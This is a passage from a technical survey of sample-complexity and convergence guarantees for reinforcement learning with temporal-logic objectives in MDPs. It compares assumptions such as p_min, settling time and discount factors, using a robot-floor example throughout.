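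The learner has to recognise an end component before collapsing it, and needs p_min to tell a locked door from one that rarely opens. Brázdil and colleagues simulate a run of 3i³ steps and take the states and actions that occur more than i times as a candidate end component. Their lemma bounds the probability that the candidate is not an end component, but the bound shrinks extremely slowly as i grows. For the toy floor with p_min = 0.1, reducing the bound to 1% takes an i of about 10¹², which means a run of about 3 × 10³⁶ steps. The method extends to LTL through the product, where an end component gets the value 1 if it contains an accepting end component, and 0 if it has neither an accepting part nor an exit. Brázdil and colleagues ran experiments only with a companion algorithm that knows the transition probabilities.

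Ashok and colleagues made the approach practical for reachability by keeping a count for every transition. With p_min = 0.1 and an error of 0.01, 44 failed pushes are enough to treat the door as locked. The algorithm then "deflates" the end component by lowering the hall's upper bound to that of its best exit, the short route. Suppose the robot has tried the short route 1,000 times and reached the dock 900 times. Hoeffding's inequality gives an error margin of 0.048 for each frequency, so the algorithm assigns at least 0.852 of the probability to the dock and at least 0.052 to the stairs. The remaining 0.096 could lead anywhere. Counting it as failure gives a lower bound of 0.852, and counting it as success gives an upper bound of 0.948. The upper bound also requires 44 samples of each action at the bottom of the stairs, to confirm that none leads back up.

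This algorithm doesn't need to know the number of states, and the owner can stop it at any time. It alternates between simulation and calculation. It allots half of δ to the first calculation, a quarter to the next and so on, so the total probability of error stays within δ however many calculations it runs. When it stops, the interval for the optimal value may still have width 1. Ashok and colleagues prove that some schedule of simulations achieves any chosen precision ε, but they call the number of simulations infeasibly large.

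They tested the algorithm on 16 benchmark models, including five with an opponent, for 30 minutes each. Given only p_min, the algorithm produced an interval narrower than 0.1 on six models, while on five the interval still had width 1. They then also gave it the number of successors of each state-action pair. This amounts to giving it the graph, because it can sample each pair until every successor has appeared. The interval was then narrower than 0.1 on all 16 models and narrower than 0.01 on 15. On one model with 956 states, the width fell from 1 to practically 0. By their calculation, the earlier algorithm would need at least 10¹⁷ steps on each model before its first update.

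### Learning from a generative model

Voloshin and colleagues combine a generative model with a known lower bound β on p_min. Their learner handles any LTL formula and a cost as well: among the policies with the highest satisfaction probability, it looks for the cheapest. It works in the product and follows the split between graph and probabilities closely:

1. Sample every state and action about 1/β times, up to logarithms, and compute the accepting end components from the transitions seen.
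2. In each of them, find a cheap policy that keeps visiting an accepting state.
3. Find the policy that is most likely to reach one of these components, and among equally good ones the cheapest.
4. Follow the policy from step 3 until the robot enters a component, then switch to the one from step 2.

In step 2, the policy occasionally picks a random action that keeps the robot inside the component. This guarantees that the robot visits every state there infinitely often, but a single patrol could take exponentially long if the costs don't reward speed.

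The first step contributes only 1/β to the sample bound. The rest depends on V̄, an upper bound on the expected cost of reaching a component, which is a property of the unknown environment. Suppose each push on a two-door floor costs 1 and a door opens with probability 0.01, so V̄ is at least 100. The bound for getting the satisfaction probability right to within 0.05 and the cost to within 1 is then on the order of 10¹⁴ samples per state and action, compared with 100 for learning the graph. The calculation with relative errors gives about 360,000 for the same floor, but doesn't include cost. Much of the difference probably comes from the analysis, which measures errors in absolute terms.

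In practice the learner needs far fewer samples than the bound requires. In a version of Pac-Man where the agent had to collect food and always avoid a ghost, the theory required about 350 samples per state-action pair just to find the accepting end components, but the learner had a good policy after 11. However, each test lasted at most 100 steps, and with 11 samples a learner misses a transition of probability 0.1 almost a third of the time. The experiment shows that the policy avoids the ghost for a while, but it is weaker evidence that the policy always will.

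| | What the learner must know | Access | Objective | Samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fu and Topcu | T, and in effect the graph | Runs, with restarts in random states | LTL | Polynomial in \|S\|, \|A\|, T, 1/ε and 1/δ |
| Brázdil and colleagues | p_min, and limits on the numbers of states and actions | Runs from the initial state | Reachability, with an extension to LTL | Finite but astronomically large |
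| Ashok and colleagues | p_min | Runs from the initial state | Reachability | No practical bound for a chosen ε; an interval at any time |
| Voloshin and colleagues | β ≤ p_min, and limits on the costs | Generative model | LTL with costs | About 1/β per pair for the graph, plus terms in V̄ and in how fast runs mix inside each component |

### Why no sample can confirm the assumption

All but the first of these algorithms assume that the p_min they are given is correct, and samples cannot verify this. Suppose a test draws a million samples and, on a floor where every nonzero probability is at least 0.01, accepts that bound 99% of the time. If one action on that floor gains another successor with probability 10⁻⁹, the bound becomes false. But all million samples miss the new successor with probability at least 99.9%, and then they look just like samples from the original floor. The test therefore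 still accepts the bound at least 98.9% of the time. A test that draws more samples fails in the same way if the new successor is rarer.

But data can refute the claim. If a successor appears only once in 10,000 samples of the same state and action, its probability is almost certainly below 0.01, because at 0.01 it would have appeared about 100 times.

Voloshin and colleagues overstate the point when they write that without a known lower bound even infinite data cannot verify a formula. With infinitely many samples of every state-action pair, a learner would see every possible transition with probability 1. But without the bound, it cannot know after any finite number of samples that it has seen them all.

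### Where a lower bound can come from

The bound has to come from knowledge of how the environment works. Ashok and colleagues give the example of chemical reaction systems, where scientists typically know bounds on the reaction rates. They also cite models written in the language of PRISM, a widely used program for checking probabilistic systems. One can derive the bound from the text of such a model without listing its states.

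A simulator's code can also provide a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, but the smallest number in the code may not be the smallest transition probability. If one step of the simulation moves ten doors at once, and each sticks independently with probability 0.5, every joint outcome has probability 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. Even without reading the code, we know that a simulator that decides each transition with a single 32-bit random number cannot produce a nonzero probability below 2⁻³². But with a bound that low, finding the transition graph takes about 20 billion samples per state and action.

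A designer can also make the bound true by choosing a coarse model. In the grid world that Fu and Topcu use for their robot experiments, a move ends in the intended cell or one next to it, with probabilities that depend on whether the ground is pavement, grass, gravel or sand. The model leaves out events such as a motor failure or a move that goes two cells too far. Leaving them out keeps p_min comfortably large, but any guarantee then applies to the model. It carries over to the real robot only for a limited service life, because even very rare events can become certain to happen over an infinite run.

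### What the guarantee is worth if the bound is wrong

If the true p_min is higher than the owner's figure, the learner only takes more samples than it needs, but if it is lower, the guarantee can fail. Suppose the owner declares p_min = 0.01, but the short route causes a fall once in 10,000 trips. If the robot makes 459 trips without a fall, the learner concludes that a fall is impossible and certifies that the short-route policy satisfies G F dock with probability 1, when the true probability is 0. This happens about 95.5% of the time, although the declared error for this transition was 1%.

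The robot may still last a long time, since it has a 90% chance of surviving its first thousand trips, but the 459 test trips aren't enough evidence to expect this. Without an assumption about p_min, they show with 99% confidence only that the risk of a fall is below 1% per trip, which keeps the total risk under 5% for just five trips. Showing with the same confidence that the total risk is under 5% for a thousand trips takes about 92,000 test trips without a fall. An owner who doubts the value of p_min can therefore choose the number of samples based on the robot's service life. The resulting guarantee covers only that period, but it is valid however rare falls are.

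Some conclusions depend on p_min more than others. Suppose the locked door in the earlier example does open, once in a million pushes, and leads to the dock. The optimal value for the task F dock is then 1, because the robot can keep pushing. The algorithm of Ashok and colleagues stops trying the door after 44 pushes and reports an upper bound of 0.948, which is wrong. Its lower bound of 0.852 is still correct, because it is based on trips that ended at the dock. For reachability, a wrong p_min can therefore make the learner miss a better policy, but the lower bound remains correct. For G ¬stairs or G F dock, even the lower bound depends on the claim that some component has no exit. A wrong p_min is most harmful for these tasks, because it can lead the learner to certify an unsafe policy as safe.

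## Learning when the settling time is known

A learner can use a lower bound on p_min to work out how many samples it needs to reveal a rare transition, but the bound is a poor guide to how long the robot takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. Some environments have extremely rare transitions and still settle within a few steps, while the row of ten doors has no transition with probability below 0.1 and takes billions of steps. Infinite-horizon objectives are hard to learn because the beginning of a run may not resemble the rest of it. If the learner knows how many steps a run needs to settle, it can treat runs of that length almost as if they were infinite.

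### The precedent: mixing time

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, applied this idea to long-run average reward. They observed that a learner needs at least as many actions as the *mixing time* of the optimal policy to get close to the optimal return, because even a robot that starts with the best policy has to follow it for that long before its average reward is close to the long-run value. They then gave algorithms that take a number of actions polynomial in the mixing time, the number of states, and the number of available actions.

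*Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of mixing time. The conventional mixing time is how long the distribution over states takes to approach its steady state. The *ε-return mixing time* is how long the average reward so far takes to come within ε of its long-run value. Suppose the robot's door to the dock opens with probability 0.01 at each push, and the robot earns a reward of 1 for every step at the dock. Its long-run average is 1, but it first spends about 100 steps in the hall. Its expected average reaches 0.9 only after about 1,000 steps, which is the ε-return mixing time for ε = 0.1.

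### Recurrence time

An LTL formula comes with no reward function, so Perez and colleagues used a different measure, the *ε-recurrence time*. In a Markov chain, this is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of length T visits every state of some bottom strongly connected component twice. For an MDP, it is the largest ε-recurrence time of any positional policy.

Taking the largest value is essential. In the storeroom proof, a robot that stays in the risky room settles only when it falls. If the risk per step is d, this takes about ln(1/ε)/d steps, so T grows as the risk shrinks, unlike the horizon that Fu and Topcu use.

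The sticky door gives a chain with two states, because the robot leaves the hall with probability 0.01 per step and then stays at the dock. For ε = 0.1, it needs 230 steps to leave the hall with probability 0.9, and one more to be at the dock twice. If the learner knows only p_min, it can use a general bound that Perez and colleagues prove:

T ≤ 2|S| log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|).

With |S| = 2 and p_min = 0.01, this is about 120,000 steps, or 520 times as many as needed. A factor of 100 arises because the proof covers chains in which the run must make |S| transitions in a row, each of probability p_min, to visit every state. Each attempt would then have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, but the robot needs only one unlikely transition, so its chance is 1 in 100. Another factor of 4 arises because the proof allows two steps per attempt and requires two separate successes. The remaining factor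 of 1.3 comes from splitting ε between the two successes.

The exponent is sometimes justified. In the row of ten doors, the robot needs ten successes in a row, and a bound that uses only |S| and p_min has to cover that case too. A learner that knows T can take advantage of an easier environment.

### The ω-PAC algorithm

Perez and colleagues call their algorithm ω-PAC. It needs only runs from the initial state and doesn't need the graph. Its inputs are |S|, |A|, T, ε and δ, from which it computes a threshold

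k = |S|²T² ln(2|S||A|/δ) / (2ε²).

A state-action pair is *known* once the learner has sampled it k times. The algorithm then works as follows, with S and A taken from the product MDP:

1. Mark every pair as unknown.
2. Build a model. For known pairs, use the observed frequencies. Send every unknown pair to an extra state where the run counts as a success forever.
3. Compute a positional policy that is optimal in this model.
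4. Follow it from the initial state for T steps and record the transitions, up to k for each pair.
5. Stop and return the policy if, in the model, it cannot try an unknown pair within T steps. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The imaginary success state makes the learner explore, as in Fu and Topcu's algorithm. (The formal stopping rule in the paper requires every action in the states the policy reaches to be known. That could keep the algorithm running forever, since a policy that already looks perfect never tries the other actions. The proofs use the rule in step 5.)

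With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy is within 6ε of the optimum. This bound comes from comparing the environment and the model under a fixed positional policy, which turns both into Markov chains. After k samples, each estimated transition probability is likely to be within ε/(|S|T) of its true value. A state has at most |S| successors, so the error is at most ε/T per step and at most ε over T steps. In the environment, a run settles within T steps with probability at least 1 − ε, so in the model it does so with probability at least 1 − 2ε. The model contains only transitions that exist in the environment, so a component with no exit in the environment has none in the model.

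The same components are therefore accepting in both chains, apart from runs that don't settle in time. For each policy, the satisfaction probabilities in the two chains differ by at most 3ε, with ε from the different chances of reaching a component and 2ε from the unsettled runs. The learner compares its own policy with the best one, so the two errors add up to at most 6ε.

This argument has a gap, because the published definition of settling is slightly too weak. The proof needs the run to show that every state of the component can reach every other, and two visits to each state don't guarantee that. Suppose the robot stays in the hall with probability 0.99 at each step and otherwise moves to the dock, which it leaves again with probability d. For small d, it has been in both places twice after about 240 steps with probability 0.9, whatever the value of d. But G F hall has probability 1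 if d is positive and 0 if d is zero. If the robot first has to choose between two such hall-and-dock pairs, and only one of them has a positive d, no sample count based on T is enough for every d.

One repair is to say that a run has settled once it has visited every state of the component and then visited all of them again. The second pass starts only after the first is complete, so the run has travelled from each state to all of them. The bound in terms of p_min already covers this stricter definition, since its proof counts two complete passes.

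### How many samples ω-PAC needs

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the algorithm's current policy is worse than 9ε-optimal for at most about

|S|³|A|T³/ε⁴

steps, up to logarithmic factors. If the current policy is that bad, it must be relying on the imaginary success state, so each run of T steps reaches an unknown pair with probability at least ε. Only k|S||A| such visits can happen before every pair is known. Each takes about 1/ε runs, which suggests T × k|S||A|/ε steps, or |S|³|A|T³/ε³. The published bound has another factor of 1/ε because the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for rare events.

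This bound limits the number of bad policies, as in the definition of PAC that Alur and colleagues use, but not the time until the algorithm stops. Suppose the current policy leads to a side room once in a billion runs, and the robot has happened to see that room. The algorithm then continues until it has tried the policy's action there k times, even if the policy was good long before.

Perez and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small grid where the robot had to visit two cells repeatedly and avoid a trap. Each action was a diagonal direction. North-east, for example, moved the robot one cell north or one cell east with probability 0.4 each, and left it in place with probability 0.2. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, with T = 19, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. For these values, k is about 71 million samples per state-action pair. The algorithm took about 40 minutes, and every policy it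 returned was optimal, although the theorem guarantees only a policy within 0.3 of the optimum.

In a second test, the robot moved along a chain of 8 states and could gamble at any of them on reaching an accepting state, with a chance of success that halved from each state to the next. Perez and colleagues ran the algorithm 20 times for each of several values of k and found that a k far below the theoretical value was typically enough. They didn't vary T, so the experiments don't show how the number of samples depends on the settling time in practice.

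### Expected conditional distance

For reachability, settling can mean reaching the target. Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, define the *expected conditional distance* (ECD) of a policy as the average number of steps until a run first reaches the target, counting runs that never reach it as 0. The ECD of the environment is the smallest ECD of any optimal policy. On the toy floor, the optimal policy for F dock is the long route, which takes 2 steps on average, so the ECD is 2. The ECD stays finite even when runs can miss the target, whereas the classical shortest-path measure counts such runs as infinitely long and so becomes infinite.

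The learner receives a limit ℓ on the ECD, and has to find a policy within ε of the best among those whose ECD is at most ℓ. With n states, it proceeds in three steps:

1. Sample every action in the initial state about n⁴ℓ²/ε⁴ times, up to logarithmic factors.
2. Look in the estimated model for an unexplored state that some policy can reach within 6ℓ/ε steps with probability at least ε/(7n). If there is one, follow that policy until the robot gets there, and repeat until every action in that state has as many samples. Then look again.
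3. When no such state is left, compute the best policy for the explored part of the model, with a cut-off after 4ℓ/ε steps.

The cut-off works because at most ε/4 of all runs can reach the target after step 4ℓ/ε. Any more would by themselves raise the ECD above ℓ. A similar argument shows that the unexplored states hardly matter. Suppose a policy with ECD at most ℓ leaves the explored part and then reaches the target with probability at least ε/3. Those runs take at most 3ℓ/ε steps on average, so at least half of them arrive within 6ℓ/ε steps. The policy therefore leaves the explored part within that time with probability at least ε/6, or at least ε/7 in the model. At least one of the n states outside must then be reached with probability ε/(7n) or more, so the learner would already have explored it.

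Computing the policy in step 3 is harder than ordinary planning, because the limit applies to the average over all runs. The algorithm treats ℓ as a budget of steps and divides it among the possible next states, and the policy may give up in the middle of a run to save steps. The expected number of samples is of the order of

n⁶|A|ℓ³/ε⁶,

up to logarithmic factors. Svoboda and colleagues report no experiments.

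They also prove that some dependence on the ECD is unavoidable. In their example, the robot takes ℓ − 1 steps on average to reach a room with two exits, one to the target and one to a dead end. Until it gets there, it has to guess which exit is which. For any δ and ε below ½, every algorithm outputs at least ½(1 − 2δ)(ℓ − 2) bad policies with probability at least δ, even if it knows the graph. With ℓ = 100 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 39 bad policies. The proof depends on starting every run from the initial state. With a generative model, a single sample in the room with two exits would be enough.

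Svoboda and colleagues describe ℓ as an external parameter that the user can choose without assuming anything about the environment. The guarantee holds for every ℓ, but ℓ also changes which policies count. On a two-door floor where the correct door opens with probability 0.01, the ECD is 100. If the user sets ℓ = 50, the best policy within the limit pushes the correct door about 166 times and then gives up, which succeeds with probability 0.81, although a robot that kept pushing would succeed with probability 1. So ℓ is a soft deadline if the user picks it freely. For a guarantee about F dock itself, ℓ must be at least the environment's own ECD, which the learner doesn't know. Palasamudram and colleagues, who include all three of these researchers, take this view in 2026, listing expected distance with p_min and mixing time among the internal parameters that are typically unknown.

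*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) extends the idea to two players, one trying to reach the target and the other to prevent it. The ECD is now the expected time to the target, given that the run reaches it, when the second player chooses the strategy that makes this time longest and the first player uses the fastest of its best responses. If the ECD is at most L, a horizon of 2(L + 1)/ε steps is enough. The players can then learn with separate algorithms, without showing each other the states they visit, from about |S|³|A|L⁷/ε¹⁰ samples.

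### Nearly optimal bounds for recurrence

The bounds so far are polynomial but far from tight. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, found nearly matching upper and lower bounds for tasks such as G F dock, with a second task as a constraint. For example, the robot should maximise its probability of visiting the kitchen again and again while keeping its probability of returning to the dock again and again at 0.9 or higher.

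Under a constraint of this kind, a policy that depends only on the current state may not be optimal. Suppose the robot is safe in the hall, and the only way out leads to the dock or to the stairs, with probability ½ each. The owner wants to maximize the chance of reaching the dock while keeping the robot off the stairs with probability at least 0.9. The robot should then leave the hall with probability 0.2. A policy that depends only on the current state can't do this, because if it leaves with any positive probability at each step, it is certain to leave eventually. The robot has to toss a biased coin once, at the start, and stick to the result. Wagner and colleagues prove that a coin toss between two policies is always enough, though each of the two may have to choose actions at random.

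Their learner has a generative model and uses bounds on two properties of the environment:

- B is an upper bound on the *transient time*, the expected number of steps before a run enters a set of states that it will keep visiting forever. It must hold for every positional policy and every starting state.
- p is a lower bound on the nonzero probabilities of *internal* transitions, those that belong to a maximal end component (an end component that no larger one contains).

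The algorithm samples every pair equally often and works out the maximal end components from the transitions it has seen. It then merges each component into a single state with an extra action, "stay", which ends the run and records which of the two tasks the component can satisfy. This leaves a constrained reachability problem, which an existing algorithm for average reward can solve. The robot carries out "stay" in the real environment by picking random actions that keep it inside the component.

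This takes about

1/p + B/ε²

samples per state-action pair, up to logarithmic factors. On the toy floor, the internal transitions are those of the long route and the return from the dock, along with the certain ones at the bottom of the stairs, so p = 0.5. The fall on the short route is not internal, but it affects B. A robot that always takes the short route falls after 20 steps on average if it starts at the dock, so B = 20. With ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 8,000 samples per pair.

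Each term has a matching lower bound. The B/ε² term comes from reachability, where that term alone is enough if the robot stays at the target once it arrives. For recurrence, B alone is not enough. In Wagner and colleagues' example, one action satisfies the task with probability ½. Another leads to a place where success depends on the probability β of a certain transition. The robot can succeed with probability 1 if β is positive, and can never succeed if β = 0. Every run settles within two steps whatever β is, so B = 2, but the learner has to see the transition to know which action is better. If it knows only that β is at least p when it isn't zero, this takes about 1/p samples. The two-wing counterexample to the published definition of ε-recurrence time relies on the same weakness.

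The table compares the guarantees for a two-door floor on which doors open with probability 0.01. The figures are for a policy within 0.05 of the optimum and omit constants and logarithms. For ω-PAC, getting within 0.05 requires ε = 0.05/9, which gives T = 518.

| | Settling time | Access | Bound | Two-door floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perez and colleagues | T = 518 | Runs from the initial state | \|S\|³\|A\|T³/ε⁴ steps with a bad policy | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
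| Svoboda and colleagues | ℓ = 100 | Runs from the initial state | n⁶\|A\|ℓ³/ε⁶ samples | 9 × 10¹⁶ |
| Wagner and colleagues | B = 100, with p = 1 | Generative model | \|S\|\|A\|(1/p + B/ε²) samples | 2 × 10⁵ |

The generative model can't account for most of the difference here, because the robot already starts in the only state where it has anything to learn. The first two bounds are high mainly because their proofs add up worst-case errors at every step.

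Wagner and colleagues leave omega-regular objectives to future work. A single LTL formula becomes a recurrence task on the product of the environment and a suitable Büchi automaton, and the upper bound could apply there. But B and p would then be properties of the product, and a designer who knows them for the environment may not know them for the product. The lower bounds also don't show what is optimal for a given formula. Perez and colleagues' algorithm is slower in theory but covers every omega-regular objective.

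### Who knows the settling time?

Algorithms for average reward have long had the same problem. According to *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (2019), existing algorithms need an upper bound on the mixing time as an input, whether or not they build a model of the environment.

For reachability, an owner is probably more likely to know a settling time than p_min. The owner of a fleet of robots has records of how long they take to dock, and may consider a robot useless if it takes more than an hour. Few owners would know the probability of the least likely event that can happen on the floor. Many rare events also have little effect on the ECD. If the risk on the toy floor's short route is one in a billion, p_min is 10⁻⁹, but the ECD for F dock is still 2.

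For avoidance and patrolling, the advantage largely disappears, because T and B have to cover every positional policy, including reckless ones that nobody has run. With the same risk of one in a billion, a robot that always takes the short route needs about 6 billion steps to fall with probability 0.95, so T is about 6 billion for ε = 0.05. Harmless rare events can also make T this large. Suppose a patrolling robot strays into a cupboard once in a billion steps and comes straight back. The cupboard is part of the component, so a run has not settled until it has been there twice, which takes nearly 5 billion steps. To rule out such values of T, an owner would need roughly the same knowledge that a bound on p_min provides. Asadi and colleagues give a worst-case bound on the ECD of (1/p_min)^|S| and leave better estimates to future work.

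As with p_min, data can't confirm an upper bound on T, because a transition too rare to appear in the samples can raise T from a few hundred steps to billions.

### Setting the settling time too low

Setting T slightly too low often does no harm, because k is so large. On the two-door floor with ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and p = 0.01, the true T is 300. If the owner declares 50, ω-PAC still pushes each door about 21 million times, and each door opens about 215,000 times. Larger errors can invalidate the guarantee in two ways.

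The runs may be too short to reach an important choice. Suppose the dock is 30 rooms down a corridor, with a fork after 25 rooms where the wrong turn leads to the stairs. If T = 20, no run reaches the fork. The algorithm stops once the pairs its policy uses in the first 20 rooms are known. Its model still counts everything beyond those rooms as certain success, so the policy's choice at the fork is arbitrary. The owner can detect this error by checking whether the policy's predicted success depends on unknown pairs.

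Rare exits are harder to detect. Suppose the owner of the toy floor declares T = 20 for the task G F dock, but the short route causes a fall once in a billion trips. The algorithm uses k = 3.4 million samples per pair and misses the fall with probability 99.7%. It may then return the short route, as it might if the bound on p_min were too high. Using the correct T of 6 billion would be impractical, because it would raise k to about 3 × 10²³.

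In a game, a short horizon can also make a losing strategy look like the best one. Asadi and colleagues describe a state in which the defending player can either give the opponent an immediate 0.8 chance of reaching the target, or delay, which gives the opponent a 0.001 chance at each step. Delaying forever loses with probability 1, but over 100 steps it loses less than 10% of the time, and it is the better choice for horizons up to about 1,600 steps.

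When ℓ is too low, Svoboda and colleagues' guarantee still holds, but for a different task, as it would with a tight deadline. If the door on the toy floor's long route opens with probability 0.01 and ℓ = 2, the best policy within the limit almost always takes the short route, and the robot falls down the stairs in about one of every ten runs.

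## Convergence in the limit without a stopping time

An owner who knows neither p_min nor the settling time can still ask for a weaker guarantee. Suppose a learner outputs a policy πₙ after its n-th sample. It *converges in the limit* if, with probability 1,

V(πₙ) → V* as n → ∞.

A learner can converge in the limit without any prior knowledge of the transition probabilities, but the guarantee sets no bound on how long this takes. Even a learner that outputs arbitrary policies for its first 10¹⁰⁰ samples can converge in the limit. The guarantee rules out only learners that settle on a wrong policy however long they train, as learners with a fixed discount factor do in some environments.

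### Rewards from an automaton

Most methods of this kind are *model-free*, meaning that they never estimate the transition probabilities. The standard example is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate for each state and action of the discounted reward that will follow. After each step, it moves the estimate for the state and action just used a little towards the reward received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. For discounted rewards, the estimates converge to the true values with probability 1, as long as the learner keeps trying every action in every state and makes its corrections smaller at a suitable rate. To use Q-learning for a formula, a designer has to turn the formula into rewards on the product MDP.

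A Büchi condition requires infinitely many visits to accepting states or transitions, however infrequent, so the obvious reward of 1 per visit can favor the wrong policy. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, compare a policy that takes an accepting transition every ten steps with one that has a 0.5 probability of taking one at every step and a 0.5 probability of never taking any. The first policy is better, although its average reward per step is 0.1 and the second's is 0.5. They also show that an earlier scheme by Sadigh and colleagues, which derives positive and negative rewards from a Rabin condition, can miss the best policy.

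Their own scheme uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and adds a target state to the product. Whenever the run takes an accepting transition, it moves to the target with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is slightly below 1. The learner can make this random choice itself, so it doesn't need to know P. The task is now to reach the target. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches it with probability 1, and a run with n of them reaches it with probability 1 − ζⁿ. A policy's score is therefore its satisfaction probability plus the probability that a run fails the formula but still reaches the target. This second term approaches 0 as ζ approaches 1. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) states the theorem that every environment has a threshold below 1 such that, for any ζ above it, the policies most likely to reach the target are also the ones most likely to satisfy the formula.

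The threshold depends on the unknown probabilities. Suppose the task is G F dock, and each trip along the robot's usual corridor carries a 10⁻⁶ risk of a fall. The robot can instead move to another wing, where it can patrol safely forever, but it falls on the way with probability 0.01. Staying in the corridor satisfies the formula with probability 0, and moving satisfies it with probability 0.99. With ζ = 0.99, staying scores 0.9999 and moving scores 0.99, so the learner chooses to stay. It chooses to move only if ζ is above about 0.9999.

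If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, any ζ between 0 and 1 gives the right optimum, because only such a policy is certain to reach the target. But a policy with a nearly optimal score may still be worthless. If the other wing could be reached without risk, it would score 1 and the corridor would still score 0.9999. A learner whose estimates are off by 0.0001 could choose the corridor, where a fall is certain.

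### Discounting the automaton's rewards

With ζ = 0.9999, a successful run takes 10,000 accepting transitions on average to reach the target and receive any reward. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) points out that this delay requires long training episodes, and replaces the coin toss with a discount that applies only at accepting transitions. If each accepting transition gives a reward of 1 − ζ and multiplies later rewards by ζ, a run with n accepting transitions receives 1 − ζⁿ in total, so each policy keeps the same score but gets its rewards earlier.

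All other steps still have no discount, and Bozkurt and colleagues warn that Q-learning can then get stuck in end components. For example, if all estimates start at 1, Q-learning may never lower them. Starting at 0 can also fail. Suppose the long route is locked, so that pushing its door always leaves the robot in the hall, and the short route reaches the dock with probability 0.9. The estimate for pushing the door moves towards the highest estimate in the hall, which is never lower than its own, so it can rise but not fall. If a run of lucky trips raises the short route's estimate to 0.95, the estimate for the locked door may rise to 0.93. The short route's estimate later returns to 0.9, and the robot then prefers to push the locked door forever.

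Bozkurt and colleagues therefore discount at every step, by γ₁ in accepting states and γ₂ elsewhere, and give a reward of 1 − γ₁ in accepting states. As both factors approach 1, the ratio (1 − γ₂)/(1 − γ₁) must approach 0. The two policies from 2018 show why. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.99, the policy that accepts every ten steps has a value of 0.10 from an accepting state, while the policy that has a 50% chance of accepting at every step and otherwise never accepts has a value of 0.5. Raising γ₂ to 0.9999 increases the first value to 0.92 and leaves the second at 0.5, so the policies are ranked correctly.

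Under this condition, every policy's value tends to its satisfaction probability as γ₂ tends to 1. The product has only finitely many positional policies, so for some γ₂ close enough to 1 but still below it, the policy that is best under the rewards also has the highest satisfaction probability. Q-learning then converges to this policy, even if the learner doesn't know which transitions are possible. *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020) gives a similar scheme for automata with several accepting sets, which rewards visits to sets that the run hasn't visited recently. It too is optimal only if the discount factor is close enough to 1.

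### How close to 1 is close enough?

Discounting can make the toy floor's short route, which succeeds with probability 0.9, look better than the long route, which never fails. Bozkurt and colleagues' rewards have this effect too, because for F dock they are worth γ₂ⁿ to a robot that first docks after n steps. If the door on the long route opens with probability p at each push, and γ stands for γ₂, the long route wins only if

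1 − γ < p / (9(1 − p)).

| Chance p that the door opens | γ must be above | Effective number of steps, 1/(1 − γ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.889 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.988 | 81 |
| 0.01 | 0.9989 | 891 |
| 0.001 | 0.99989 | 8,991 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.99999989 | 9 million |

With any fixed γ, the learner converges to the wrong route if p is small enough. For γ = 0.99, this happens whenever p is below about 0.083. More training doesn't help, because the short route is better under these rewards.

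*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* criticizes methods with optimality guarantees for leaving it unclear how to choose such parameters in practice. Choosing an extreme value doesn't solve this problem. With γ = 0.99999989, an error of 10⁻⁷ in the transition probabilities can change a policy's discounted value from 1 to about 0.53, so the learner needs very accurate estimates to rank policies even if p is actually 0.5.

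### Why no discounted reward works everywhere

A cleverer reward can't avoid the threshold, because the theorem of Alur and colleagues on reaching a goal covers every discounted reward. In the robot example, their proof compares the short route with a lobby that the robot leaves only for the dock:

1. Suppose first that the short route never fails and the lobby has no exit. The rewards must then value the short route above staying in the lobby, by some gap g.
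2. Because of discounting, rewards after some step t add up to less than g/2.
3. Now give the lobby an exit to the dock, but make it so unlikely that the robot almost certainly stays inside for the first t steps. Also let the short route fail with a tiny probability. The discounted values barely change, so the short route still wins.
4. The lobby now leads to the dock with probability 1, and the short route doesn't.

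The theorem is compatible with the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues, in which every environment has a good enough discount factor. It rules out a single reward and discount factor that work for all environments, which a designer would need in order to choose them without knowing the probabilities.

The designer has more freedom if they can also change the environment, as they do by adding the target state. Alur and colleagues define a *step-wise sampling-based reduction* as a translation that may add states and coin tosses but takes at most one step in the real environment for each step in the new one. They ask whether such a translation from safety formulas to discounted reward can be *robust*, meaning that a sufficiently good policy for the rewards is always nearly optimal for the formula.

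Safety formulas such as G ¬stairs have no robust translation into discounted rewards, because the formulas are not robust. Suppose the hall is perfectly safe and its door leads to the stairs. Taking the door can still be an optimal policy in a slightly inaccurate model of the floor. The translation multiplies the real probabilities by known numbers, so the translated model is also close to the translated floor. Discounted rewards tolerate small errors, so the model's optimal policy is nearly optimal for the rewards on the translated floor. If the translation were robust, that policy would also be nearly optimal for G ¬stairs on the real floor, but taking the door there always violates the formula.

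The same proof works for any fixed number of real steps per translated step. Alur and colleagues leave open the case where this number has no limit, and note that simulating a single translated step might then take arbitrarily long.

### Translation to average reward

Unlike a discounted sum, the long-run average doesn't give late events less weight. Reachability and safety are easy to translate into it, but patrolling is harder. For G F dock, Alur and colleagues prove that no single reward machine that reads only labels works for every environment, because the dock can appear arbitrarily rarely and still infinitely often. They left open whether a designer could build a suitable machine for a given set of states and actions without knowing the transition probabilities.

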